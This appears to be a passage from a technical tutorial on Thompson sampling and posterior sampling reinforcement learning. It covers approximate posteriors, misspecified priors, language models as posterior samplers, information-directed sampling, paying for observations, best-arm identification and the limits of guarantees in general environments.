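Many reinforcement learning systems never build a model of the MDP. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each action, it moves this estimate part of the way toward the reward it received plus its estimate for the next state.

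In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) put a normal distribution around each estimate, with variance $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits, where $H$ is the highest possible value. At every step, the agent draws a value for each available action and takes the one with the highest draw. Drawing new values at every step did very badly in the chain. This agent probably avoids that problem because every estimate starts at $H$ and falls only with experience, so places it hasn't tried keep high estimates.

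The algorithm's regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms. This is $H$ times the minimax rate, but the bound holds for any fixed MDP, not just on average over a prior. The proof requires a lot of sampling noise. With 20 steps per episode, the noise's standard deviation stays above 20, the highest value an action can have, until the agent has tried an action about 1,280 times in the same state and step. In experiments, Agrawal and colleagues ran a simpler version without a proven bound, which did better than Q-learning with optimistic bonuses on a chain environment.

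## What if the posterior is approximate or the prior is wrong?

The guarantees for PSRL assume that the agent draws exactly from its posterior and that the true environment comes from its prior. In practice, the agent usually draws only approximately from its posterior, and its prior is a guess.

### Why exact draws are rare

Sampling from a beta or Dirichlet posterior is easy because the agent only has to keep counts. Russo and colleagues show how a small change to the road network example makes sampling harder. An app recommends a route each day, and the commuter reports only whether they liked it. The chance of a good rating falls along an S-shaped curve as the total travel time rises, so each rating depends on every road in the route. Multiplying the prior by hundreds of these curves gives a posterior with no standard form. The agent can calculate how probable one hypothesis is relative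 to another, but it cannot sample one directly.

### The Laplace approximation

The simplest substitute is to draw from a normal distribution that resembles the posterior. The agent finds the most probable hypothesis $\bar\phi$ and measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior density $g$ curves there. It then draws from

$$N\big(\bar\phi,\; C^{-1}\big), \qquad C = -\nabla^2 \ln g(\bar\phi)$$

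A sharper peak gives a narrower distribution. Each update requires solving one optimization problem and computing a matrix of second derivatives, which has a million entries for a thousand unknowns. Chapelle and Li sampled this way in their advertising experiment.

In the trial where treatment B should get 17.6% of patients, the approximation has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.13 for A, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.35 for B. B then gets about 21% of patients, and about 16% of its draws are impossible success rates, below 0 or above 1. The approximation works better on the log-odds, $\ln(\theta/(1-\theta))$, which can take any value, and B then gets 18.0% of patients. In an example from Russo and colleagues, the posterior for each road's travel time is log-normal, so the approximation is exact if the agent works with the logarithms of the times.

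### Langevin Monte Carlo

A normal distribution is a poor substitute for a posterior with several peaks. Monte Carlo methods can handle any shape in principle, by moving at random among hypotheses in a way that visits each region about as often as the posterior says it should. In the Langevin version, each step is

$$\phi' = \phi + \sqrt{2\epsilon}\;z + \epsilon\,\nabla \ln g(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the current hypothesis, $\phi'$ is the next one, $\epsilon$ is a small step size and $z$ is fresh normal noise. The gradient pulls toward more probable hypotheses, and the noise keeps the process from settling at a peak. Without it, every draw would end at a peak and the agent would be close to greedy.

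The agent uses the position after many steps as its draw. This takes a lot of computation because each step normally uses all the past data, although some versions use a random subset. On the route-rating problem, Russo and colleagues found that the posterior became much narrower in some directions than in others, which forces the steps to be tiny. Rescaling the directions helped a lot. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) presents versions for bandits that have logarithmic regret and need an amount of computation that does not grow with the number of rounds.

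### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

The bootstrap gets its randomness by fitting a model to past observations drawn at random, with repeats allowed. This alone explores badly at the start. If an arm has failed on its only trial, resampling can only produce failures for that arm, so its estimated success rate is always zero. Russo and colleagues therefore also draw a random hypothesis from the prior each time and penalize the fitted model for being far from it. The prior draw supplies most of the variation when there is little data, and resampling supplies most of it when there is a lot.

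Refitting a model from scratch for every decision is slow, so ensemble sampling keeps a fixed set of $N$ models and updates them as data arrive. Each model starts from its own prior draw and gives each new observation a random whole-number weight with an average of one. That weight is zero about 37% of the time, so the models effectively learn from different data. To act, the agent picks one model at random and takes the action that is best under that model. Each round requires $N$ updates, however long the history is.

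A small ensemble can miss a good option. If five models are independent draws from the posterior in the trial above, there is a 38% chance that none of them favors B. If none does, the agent gives only A until the results for A change at least one model's ranking.

Epistemic neural networks are designed to produce predictions as varied as a large ensemble's from a single network. The network takes a random index as input, along with the usual description of the situation. The agent draws one index and holds it fixed, so the network's predictions represent a single consistent hypothesis. Training makes the predictions similar across indices where there is plenty of data, and a fixed random component keeps them different where there isn't. An ensemble is the special case in which the index selects one of several separate models. In the most common design, a small add-on to an ordinary network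 handles the index, so predicting with a new index takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

Russo and colleagues compared some of these methods with exact Thompson sampling on problems where exact sampling is feasible. On a problem with three arms, the Laplace approximation and the bootstrap performed much like exact sampling. The bootstrap also came close to exact sampling on the road network with shared delays.

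### How a small error can ruin the guarantee

However, even a good approximation can lose a lot of reward. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that regret can grow in proportion to $T$ even if the approximation error stays below a tiny constant in every round.

They measure the error between the posterior $\Pi$ and the approximation $Q$ by a family of distances called α-divergences:

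$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q) = \frac{1-\int \pi(x)^\alpha q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The two most familiar members are relative entropies. The formula becomes the average of $\ln(\pi/q)$ under the posterior as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and the average of $\ln(q/\pi)$ under the approximation as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

A small error for $\alpha = 1$ allows too much exploration. Suppose arm 1 is better, and $Q$ divides the posterior probability that arm 1 is better by $r$ and assigns the rest to arm 2. The error is at most $\ln r$, even when that posterior probability is close to 1. An error limit of 0.01 lets the agent choose arm 2 at least 1% of the time forever. For arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, that loses about 1,000 successes in a million rounds, compared with about 68 for exact sampling. More data can't help, because the posterior is already right and the error comes from how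 the agent samples from it.

An approximation can have a small error for $\alpha = 0$ and still explore too little. Suppose a website tests a new design and, under the prior, its advantage over the old one is independent of how well the old one does. Trials of the old design then give no information about which is better. If the agent gives the old design a 90% chance of being better, an approximation that always favors it has an error of $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105. The agent never tries the new design, so the 90% and the error never change. If the new design is in fact better, the agent loses the full difference between the two designs in every round.

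A little random exploration fixes this second failure. Phan and colleagues proved that for $\alpha \le 0$, regret grows more slowly than $T$ if the agent sometimes picks an arm uniformly at random, with a probability that falls toward zero slowly enough that every arm keeps getting trials. A probability of $1/t$ in round $t$ is enough, and it adds only about 14 random choices in a million rounds. With these trials, the posterior probability that the best arm is optimal approaches 1. Any approximation that still made the agent pick another arm often would then have a huge error, because it would give substantial probability to something that has almost none under the posterior. The proof therefore works even if the error limit is large.

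Phan and colleagues designed these approximations to fail, and they stress that an approximate method can still achieve low regret. But two popular methods showed the second problem in their simulations, which had 50 arms and ran for 3,000 rounds. One was an ensemble of five models, and the other was mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by independent normal distributions. Mean-field draws are too narrow when the unknowns are correlated. With two unknowns and a correlation of 0.9, the spread shrinks to 44% of its true size. Adding some random choices reduced the regret of both methods.

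Limiting the error for both $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ would rule out both examples. The approximation under which the old design always looks better has infinite error for $\alpha = 1$, and the one that leads to arm 2 being chosen repeatedly has an error for $\alpha = 0$ that grows without limit. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) points out that a small value of one divergence doesn't force the others to be large, so an approximation can meet both limits.

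### When the prior is wrong

An exact draw from the wrong posterior can also increase regret. Russo and colleagues simulated three advertisements with average click rates of about 2%, 1% and 0.5%. An agent with a uniform prior had higher regret than one whose prior matched these rates. Under a uniform prior, an advertisement must be shown 48 times without a click before its estimated click rate falls to 2%.

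How much reward can a slightly wrong prior lose? Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that over $T$ rounds, the expected loss compared with using the right prior is at most

$$2\,T^2\,\epsilon\,B$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible difference between two arms' average rewards. The total-variation distance $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors assign to the same event.

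The $T^2$ factor arises because errors accumulate over rounds. In any round, the posteriors under the two priors differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average, so the two agents choose differently with probability at most $2\epsilon$. The probability that their histories diverge by the end is therefore at most $2T\epsilon$, and a run that diverges can lose up to $TB$.

If a news site shows each visitor ten articles and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the loss is at most 2 clicks out of a possible 10. With 50 articles, the bound is 50 clicks, which is the most a visitor could make, so it guarantees nothing. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because when there are far more arms than rounds, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about $T^2\epsilon/2$, a quarter of the bound when $B$ is 1.

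The bound is also uninformative when the prior gives the truth very little weight. If the environment is a hypothesis with prior probability $p$, the right prior would put all its weight on that hypothesis, so $\epsilon$ is $1-p$. With $p$ at 1%, the bound is almost $2T^2$, while the agent can lose at most $T$.

Liu and Li give a more useful result here. For two arms and two hypotheses, they show a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Ignoring constants, this reaches $T$ when $p$ is $1/T$, so over 10,000 rounds there is no useful guarantee if $p$ is below one in 10,000. With enough rounds, even a tiny prior weight on the truth is usually sufficient, which Simchowitz and colleagues call the "grain of truth" argument. But if the prior gives the truth no weight at all, Bayes' rule can never raise it. Liu and Li note that EXP4, a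 non-Bayesian algorithm that uses the prior as starting weights for a set of experts, depends on $p$ in the same way up to logarithms.

Thompson sampling has good guarantees with a uniform prior, even though that prior gives every exact success rate a probability of zero. Nearby success rates predict nearly the same results, so the prior only needs to put enough probability near the true rate. In Liu and Li's hard cases, no two hypotheses predict nearly the same results.

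If an agent faces many similar tasks, it can learn the prior from earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on six arms in two groups of three, with highly correlated rewards within each group and only ten rounds per task. An agent that learned just the average reward of each arm improved at first, but its performance leveled off well below that of an agent that knew the right prior. An agent that also learned the correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks ended up performing nearly as well as the one that knew the right prior.

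### Language models as posterior samplers

For many tasks described in ordinary language, nobody can write down a posterior as a formula. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, carried out PSRL with text instead. Their agent uses a language model in three roles:

1. The sampler reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes down one plausible hypothesis.
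2. The policy chooses each action in the episode as if that hypothesis were true.
3. The updater reads what happened and rewrites the summary.

In the word game Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right. The first summary describes all words without repeated letters as equally likely. The sampler proposes a word, the policy enters it letter by letter, and the updater records the feedback. An episode with $H$ actions takes $H+2$ calls to the model. Each guess is an episode of five actions, so six guesses take 42 calls. A game cost about 11 cents with GPT-4o, the default model in the experiments.

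| Task | Set-up | Runs | Result for the PSRL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | five arms, one with success rate 0.6 and four with 0.4; 100 rounds | 20 | lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, with enough randomness in the sampler |
| Customer service | 20 questions or proposed solutions | 20 | far better than the other agents if the prior included the true solution |
| RiverSwim | three states, six steps per episode | 40 | nearly linear regret with GPT-4o; similar to ordinary PSRL with o1-mini |
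| Combination lock | 720 possible codes, eight attempts | 20 | lowest regret of the language-model agents |
| Wordle | six attempts | 40 | lowest regret of the language-model agents |

They compared the PSRL agent with three other designs for language-model agents. Reflexion writes advice for itself after each episode. In-context reinforcement learning puts past episodes in the prompt. In-context policy iteration uses language models to simulate the environment. It never earned a reward in Wordle or the combination lock. On RiverSwim, Reflexion stopped swimming upstream and kept collecting the small reward. In-context reinforcement learning did the same in 60% of runs, and found the best policy in just over 25%. In Wordle, the best of these three designs was not significantly better than the PSRL agent with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

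The sampler's output can differ from a true posterior draw because its randomness depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a language model's output is. At a temperature of 1 or below, many bandit runs were close to greedy because the "sample" favored whichever arm had succeeded most often. At 1.2, the choices looked more like Thompson sampling. The method doesn't ensure that its probabilities match the posterior, so someone has to tune the temperature on a case with a known answer. The good bandit result also comes from only 20 short runs.

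The written summary can be wrong too. In a four-state RiverSwim, the updater kept correct counts, but the samples kept including nonexistent transitions with made-up rewards long after an exact posterior would have ruled them out. Occasionally the updater dropped a transition from the summary, which stopped all progress if the agent needed that transition to reach the large reward. In the customer service task, the model wrote its own list of likely causes and sometimes left out the true one, which is equivalent to a prior that gives the truth no weight.

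Other failures came from planning. Even with an accurate sample, the policy sometimes misread the probabilities or chose the small nearby reward, and with four states the agent's regret again grew linearly. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-mini was enough to fix the three-state version, so newer models might well handle the four-state one.

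### Fine-tuning a model to produce the samples

Ordinary Thompson sampling also becomes impossible when there are too many candidates to search after every draw, such as the $20^{100}$ possible proteins made of 100 amino acids. In *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025) avoid this search by training a language model so that its probability of generating a candidate approaches the probability that the candidate is the best. Each output then serves as the agent's choice.

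A Gaussian process keeps track of what the agent has learned, with an expected reward $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ for each candidate $x$. If $\pi_x$ is the probability that the model generates $x$, training raises

$$\mathcal V(\pi) = \sum_x \pi_x\Big(\mu_x + \sigma_x\sqrt{-2\ln \pi_x}\Big)$$

The second term adds a bonus for trying uncertain candidates that the model rarely generates. The bonus is about 3 standard deviations for a candidate with a 1% probability, and 1.2 for one with a 50% probability.

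Even if training works perfectly, the model's output differs from a true posterior draw, because the policy that maximizes $\mathcal V$ only approximates Thompson sampling. Suppose two arms have normal posteriors with the same means and standard deviations as the posteriors of treatments A and B. Exact sampling would pick B about 16% of the time, but the maximizing policy picks it about 29% of the time, so it explores more.

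In practice, the model also lags behind this target because it takes only a few training steps between observations. Menet and colleagues proved a regret bound with two parts. The first grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ if the amount the agent can learn about the rewards grows slowly. The second is the sum, over all rounds, of the model's shortfall from the highest possible $\mathcal V$. If that shortfall never shrinks, the second part grows in proportion to $T$, as in Phan and colleagues' examples.

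They tested the method with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: improving an answer to a frequently asked question, finding heat-stable proteins, and designing six-qubit quantum circuits that reach a low energy. The seven baselines were sampling from the unchanged model, Thompson sampling over 1,000 candidates generated in advance, two reinforcement learning methods, two kinds of evolutionary search, and Thompson sampling through prompts alone. Across 25 runs per task, the fine-tuned model found good candidates with the fewest evaluations.

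These experiments measured the best candidate found so far, while the theorem limits the total loss over all the candidates tried. The results still support the theorem's practical implication that it is better to start from a good model and change it cautiously. Omitting the number of qubits from the prompt made the circuits much worse. A high learning rate helped at first, but progress then stalled as the model lost its earlier knowledge.

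### Needing less of a posterior

Another option is to avoid most of the posterior. Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, puts a prior only on *which arm is best*. For each arm $j$, the agent finds the success rates that fit the data best among those under which $j$ is the best arm. If $\bar L(j)$ is the likelihood of the data under those rates and $Q_0(j)$ is the arm's prior probability, the agent chooses arm $j$ with probability

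$$Q(j) = \frac{\bar L(j)\,Q_0(j)}{\sum_k \bar L(k)\,Q_0(k)}$$

In the two-treatment example, the best fit with A ahead has success rates of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. The best fit with B at least as good has 0.75 for both, and the data are 70% as likely under it as under the first fit. With equal priors, B therefore gets 41% of patients instead of 17.6%. The rule explores more when there is little data because it uses only the single best fit for each arm and does not account for how wide a range of rates fits nearly as well.

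This difference does little harm in the long run. With normally distributed rewards, the rule achieves the Lai-Robbins constant in almost every run, and its expected regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$.

Wang's rule has an advantage when the agent knows something about the arms that is hard to express as a prior. For example, a drug's benefit might rise with the dose up to some point and then fall. Ordinary Thompson sampling would have to draw whole sets of averages that obey this constraint, which can be slow. Wang's rule only has to solve one optimization problem per arm, and it needs very few trials of doses far from the best one. For a distant dose to be best, every dose in between would have to be at least as good as the current leader, and trials of the leader's neighbors soon show that they aren't.

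Wang's simulation had 12 arms with this single-peaked shape and ran for 20,000 rounds. The long-run formulas give a regret of about 593 for an agent that ignores the shape and 165 for one that uses it. When no agent used the shape, ordinary Thompson sampling did best, and Wang's rule was slightly ahead of UCB. When Wang's rule used the shape, its regret stayed close to 165, and it had far fewer bad runs than three algorithms designed for such constraints. The method is less useful when there are very many arms, as with the 184,756 routes to work, because each arm needs its own optimization.

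## When does it fail to seek the information it needs?

Even with an exact posterior and the right prior, Thompson sampling can learn far more slowly than it should. It only takes actions that would be best if some hypothesis were true, so it never takes an action just to find something out.

### A revealing action

Suppose there are ten arms. One always gives a reward of 1, the other nine always give 0, and the agent assigns each arm the same probability of being the good one. An eleventh action also gives 0, but it reveals which arm is good.

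An agent that starts with the eleventh action, which pays nothing but reveals the good arm, loses one round's reward and then makes no more mistakes. A Thompson sampling agent instead draws a hypothesis such as "arm 7 is good" and tries that arm. If the arm fails, the agent rules it out and draws again. The number of failures before it finds the good arm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it wastes 4.5 tries on average. With a thousand arms it would waste 499.5, while an agent that started with the revealing action would still lose only one round's reward. Thompson sampling never chooses the revealing action, because an action that pays nothing isn't the best one under any hypothesis.

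This example simplifies one from Russo and Van Roy (2014), *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*. They point out that UCB fails in the same way, because even an optimistic estimate of the revealing action's reward is too low.

In another of their examples, gathering information doesn't reduce the expected reward. Suppose one of 1,024 ingredients works, and the reward from a mixture is the share of it that consists of that ingredient. A single ingredient has a 1 in 1,024 chance of yielding a reward of 1. A mixture of half the ingredients has a 1 in 2 chance of yielding 1/512, so its expected reward is the same. But testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates halves the list, so ten tests are enough to find the right one. Whichever ingredient works, the best action is to use it alone, so Thompson sampling tests ingredients one at a time and fails about 511 times on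 average. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an experiment on a similar problem, in which an agent that sought information needed exponentially fewer steps.

PSRL has the same weakness. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a robot delivering a package in an unfamiliar building. Under PSRL, the robot spends each episode trying another office that might be the right one. If the lobby had a directory, the robot would not read it, because any MDP it samples already specifies where to go.

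This problem doesn't arise when arms are unrelated and the only way to learn about an arm is to try it. There, *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling picks a wrong arm at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy over any number of rounds. The ten-arm example exceeds that limit, with 4.5 mistakes against 1, because the revealing action provides information about all the other arms.

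### Why it never asks

A question to a mentor is also a revealing action. Suppose that asking costs $c$ and that the agent can still take any action $a$ afterwards. If $R(a \mid h)$ is the average reward of $a$ under hypothesis $h$, then for every $h$

$$\max_a R(a \mid h) \;>\; \max_a R(a \mid h) - c$$

The left side is the best the agent can do under $h$ without asking, and the right side is the best it can do if it asks. Asking is therefore never optimal under a sampled hypothesis, however small the cost and however uncertain the agent. An answer is valuable only to an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and Thompson sampling makes the agent plan as if the sampled one were true. The exception is when asking itself brings a reward, for example because the mentor can see something about the patient that the agent can't.

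The consequences are worst when asking is the only way to learn. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied agents that see a reward only if they ask to, and incur a penalty each time they ask. For instance, a clinical trial may need an expensive test to find out whether a treatment worked. The agent still receives the rewards it doesn't see, and its goal is to maximize total reward minus total penalties. They note that such an agent can't use Thompson sampling or optimism to decide when to ask.

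In the example with treatments A and B, an agent that never pays to see results would keep giving B to 17.6% of patients. It would lose 0.066 recoveries per patient on average, or 660 over 10,000 patients. Always giving A would lose only 220, because trying B teaches the agent nothing if it never sees the results. Either way, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, because the agent never finds out which treatment is better.

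### When to pay for an observation

An agent that uses Thompson sampling therefore needs a separate rule for asking. The obvious rule, paying whenever one more observation is worth more than it costs, can make the agent stop much too early. Suppose arm 1 is known to succeed half the time, while arm 2 succeeds 75% of the time with probability 0.2 and 25% of the time otherwise. One success on arm 2 raises its expected success rate from 35% to 46%, which is still below 50%. A single observation can't change the agent's choice, so it is worth nothing under this rule. Two successes would raise the estimate to 60% and change the choice.

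Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row, $\hat m$, would bring the second-best arm level with the leader. The agent pays as long as

$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\hat R$$

where $\hat R$ is the expected loss from committing to the current leader for all the remaining rounds, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the designer chooses. For treatments A and B, their formula gives $\hat m = 2$. With 100 patients left, committing to A would lose about 2.2 recoveries, so if $\alpha = 1$ the agent pays as long as an observation costs less than about 1.1 recoveries. Once it stops paying, it stops for good, because its beliefs no longer change and there is less and less time left to use new information. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different costs.

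For MDPs, they kept PSRL for choosing actions and added a calculation of how many times to observe each reward. This number is proportional to the episodes left times how much the agent would gain per episode from knowing the reward, divided by the cost of an observation. An agent shouldn't pay to see a reward that it will collect whatever it does, unless seeing it gives information about other rewards. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, instead include the decision to pay in planning over the agent's future beliefs.

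Even the best rule has higher regret than it would in an ordinary bandit. Detecting a gap of $\Delta$ between the arms takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations, and each one now adds $c$ to the regret instead of about $\Delta$, even if the arms are nearly tied. The worst case is a gap where the regret from these observations equals the $\Delta T$ lost by always picking the wrong arm. Regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

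### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed a more general remedy. Under information-directed sampling (IDS), the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi$ to make the information ratio, which appears in their regret bound, as small as possible:

$$\pi_t = \arg\min_\pi \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta_t(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g_t(a)}$$

Here $\Delta_t(a)$ is the reward the agent expects to lose by taking action $a$, and $g_t(a)$ is the information it expects to gain.

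In the ten-arm example, trying an arm loses 0.9 on average and provides 0.325 nats, so its ratio is 2.49. The revealing action loses 1 but provides all 2.30 nats, so its ratio is 0.43. No mixture of actions does better, so the agent uses the revealing action immediately. With two or three arms, it would try the arms instead. This is the right choice in every case, because trying the arms wastes at most one round on average when there are three or fewer.

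The ratio is still only a rough guide to the value of information. If the revealing action were as bad as 3 wasted tries instead of 1, using it immediately would still be better than wasting 4.5 tries, but the agent would have only about a 10% chance of using it in the first round.

An agent using IDS can also decide when to check a result. Suppose that checking the result of a treatment counts as losing a tenth of a recovery. In the example with treatments A and B, the agent would give A without checking the result about 94% of the time, and give B and check the result the other 6%. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (2020) extends the guarantees for IDS to a broad class of problems in which the agent doesn't automatically see its rewards.

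The agent never has to mix more than two actions. If each action is a point on a graph of expected loss against information, the possible mixtures fill the polygon around those points. The lowest ratio is always on an edge of the polygon, and an edge joins two actions, so the agent can find the best mixture by checking every pair.

For any given beliefs, the ratio under IDS is at most the ratio under Thompson sampling, so Russo and Van Roy's upper bounds for Thompson sampling also apply to IDS. IDS also did better on ordinary bandits, where no action is purely informative. With ten arms, uniformly drawn success rates and 1,000 rounds, its average regret was 18.0, against 28.1 for Thompson sampling. With normally distributed rewards, a simplified version of IDS had lower average regret than Thompson sampling, 58.4 against 69.1, but its regret exceeded 158 in the worst 5% of runs, against 127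 for Thompson sampling.

The agent has to estimate the loss and the information for every action, which takes much more computation than Thompson sampling and grows with the square of the number of actions. With ten arms, each decision took about 11 milliseconds, roughly 440 times as long as under Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, it took 186 milliseconds, roughly 6,600 times as long. If the posterior has no convenient formula, the agent can estimate both quantities from many posterior draws, so a method for sampling hypotheses is useful here as well. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* suggests prompting language models to score each action's expected regret and information gain.

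It also matters that IDS weighs information against reward instead of simply seeking as much information as possible. *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) compares several rules for choosing one step of a short design problem, with the special rule switched off afterwards:

| Rule for the chosen step | Regret at that step | Regret at the end |
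|---|---|---|
| Most information | 1.190 | 0.029 |
| IDS | 0.646 | 0.049 |
| Vanilla | 0.676 | 0.088 |

In this example, IDS lost no more than the vanilla rule at the chosen step and ended with a little over half the vanilla rule's regret. Seeking only information gave the best final result but nearly doubled the loss at that step.

IDS looks only one step ahead, so it can miss information that takes several steps to collect. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives the example of an arm that reveals the best action only after the agent has sampled it twice. The first sample provides no information, so a rule that counts only the next observation assigns that sample no value. A tuberculosis skin test works the same way, since a nurse injects a substance at one visit and reads the result at another, and the first visit alone is useless.

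### Too little time or too many arms

Thompson sampling can also seek more information than the agent has time to use. It ignores how many rounds remain, so it gives treatment B to the last patient with the same 17.6% probability, although no later patient can benefit from the result. Russo and colleagues describe a gambler who plays a machine with many arms until friends arrive. If the gambler expects to have fewer plays than there are arms, settling for a good arm early makes sense.

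Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, analyze an extreme case with infinitely many arms. Each arm pays a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals it exactly. Some untried arm is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new arm every round and earns 0.5 on average forever.

Their alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, aims for an action that is good enough. The agent draws a hypothesis as usual but takes the first arm, in a fixed order, that pays at least $1-\epsilon$ under that hypothesis. Finding such an arm takes about $1/\epsilon$ tries, each losing about 1/2. After that, the agent loses $\epsilon/2$ per round on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is roughly

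$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

which is lowest at $\epsilon = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, where it equals $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Thompson sampling loses $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent should accept any arm that pays at least 0.9, and it loses about 10 instead of 50.

The entropy of the target explains the difference. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes 13.8 nats of information, and this number grows without limit as arms are added. Identifying the first arm whose reward is at least 0.9 takes about 3.3 nats, however many arms there are. But the designer has to choose $\epsilon$, and a value that suits a short experiment would waste reward in a long one.

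### Finding the best arm

Sometimes the rewards during the experiment hardly matter. For example, an engineer who tests aircraft designs in a simulator only wants to know which design is best, and a failed simulation harms nobody. Thompson sampling is slow to identify the best design because it soon uses nearly all its trials on the one that looks best so far, while most of the remaining uncertainty is about the others.

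For arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent tries the worse arm about $49 \ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, so its chance of picking that arm in round $t$ is about $49/t$. By probability matching, this is also the average probability it still assigns to the worse arm being better. It therefore needs roughly 49,000 rounds to become 99.9% sure which arm is better, while splitting the rounds evenly between the arms typically takes about 940. Both methods try the worse arm roughly 500 times in the process, but Thompson sampling spreads those trials over a much longer period.

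Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, fixed this with a small change called top-two Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a hypothesis and call its best arm the leader.
2. Flip a coin. On heads, try the leader.
3. On tails, keep drawing hypotheses until one has a different best arm, and try that arm.

With two arms and a fair coin, the trials are split evenly between the arms. With more arms, half the trials go to the leader in the long run and the rest go mainly to its most plausible rivals. Russo proved that the agent's doubt about which arm is best then shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. If the designer sets the coin's bias correctly for the problem, no other rule has a faster exponential rate. A fair coin achieves at least half the best rate on every problem, so the agent needs at most about twice as many trials to become very sure. In fourteen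 simulated problems, the fair coin performed about as well as the best bias.

*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to any rewards within a fixed range. It also showed that the leader can be the arm with the best average so far, so the random draw in step 1 isn't essential.

These guarantees are for experiments that continue until the agent is sure enough. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, top-two rules can do badly. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) tested two of them and found that their chance of naming the wrong arm fell more slowly than exponentially as the number of trials grew, while for several other methods it fell exponentially. Top-two sampling is also a poor choice after the experiment ends, because an agent that kept using it with a fair coin would give half of all future patients something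 other than the best treatment.

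## What happens when mistakes cannot be undone?

The guarantees for PSRL assume that the environment is an MDP and that no mistake is permanent. Both assumptions often fail in medicine, where a patient's response to a drug can depend on years of medical history and a fatal mistake cannot be undone.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, dropped both assumptions. Their agent has a countable list of possible environments, in which the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history. The list can include every computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate. The true environment only has to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. They proved that Thompson sampling eventually acts almost as well as possible from its current position, but an agent can meet this standard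 even after it has ruined its prospects.

### Sampling without episodes

Without episodes, the agent needs another rule for how long to keep a sample. Leike and colleagues use the effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted future. If $\gamma_k$ is the weight of the reward at step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the total weight from step $t$ onward, then

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t < \varepsilon\}$$

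The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and draws again. With $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the effective horizon is 459 steps. Over time, $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero.

Rewards are between 0 and 1, and dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts values in the same range. Write $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ for the highest value that any policy can still achieve in the true environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, and $V^{TS}_\mu(h_t)$ for the value of continuing with Thompson sampling. The theorem is

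$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^{TS}_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the idea by dividing the hypotheses into three groups. Those in the first have optimal policies that also work well in the true environment. Those in the second predict too much reward, which the agent discovers when it follows their policies and earns less. Those in the third predict too little. Following their policies may not reveal the error, but whenever the agent draws a hypothesis from the first group, it earns more than the third group predicted. The true environment is in the first group and its probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing from that group.

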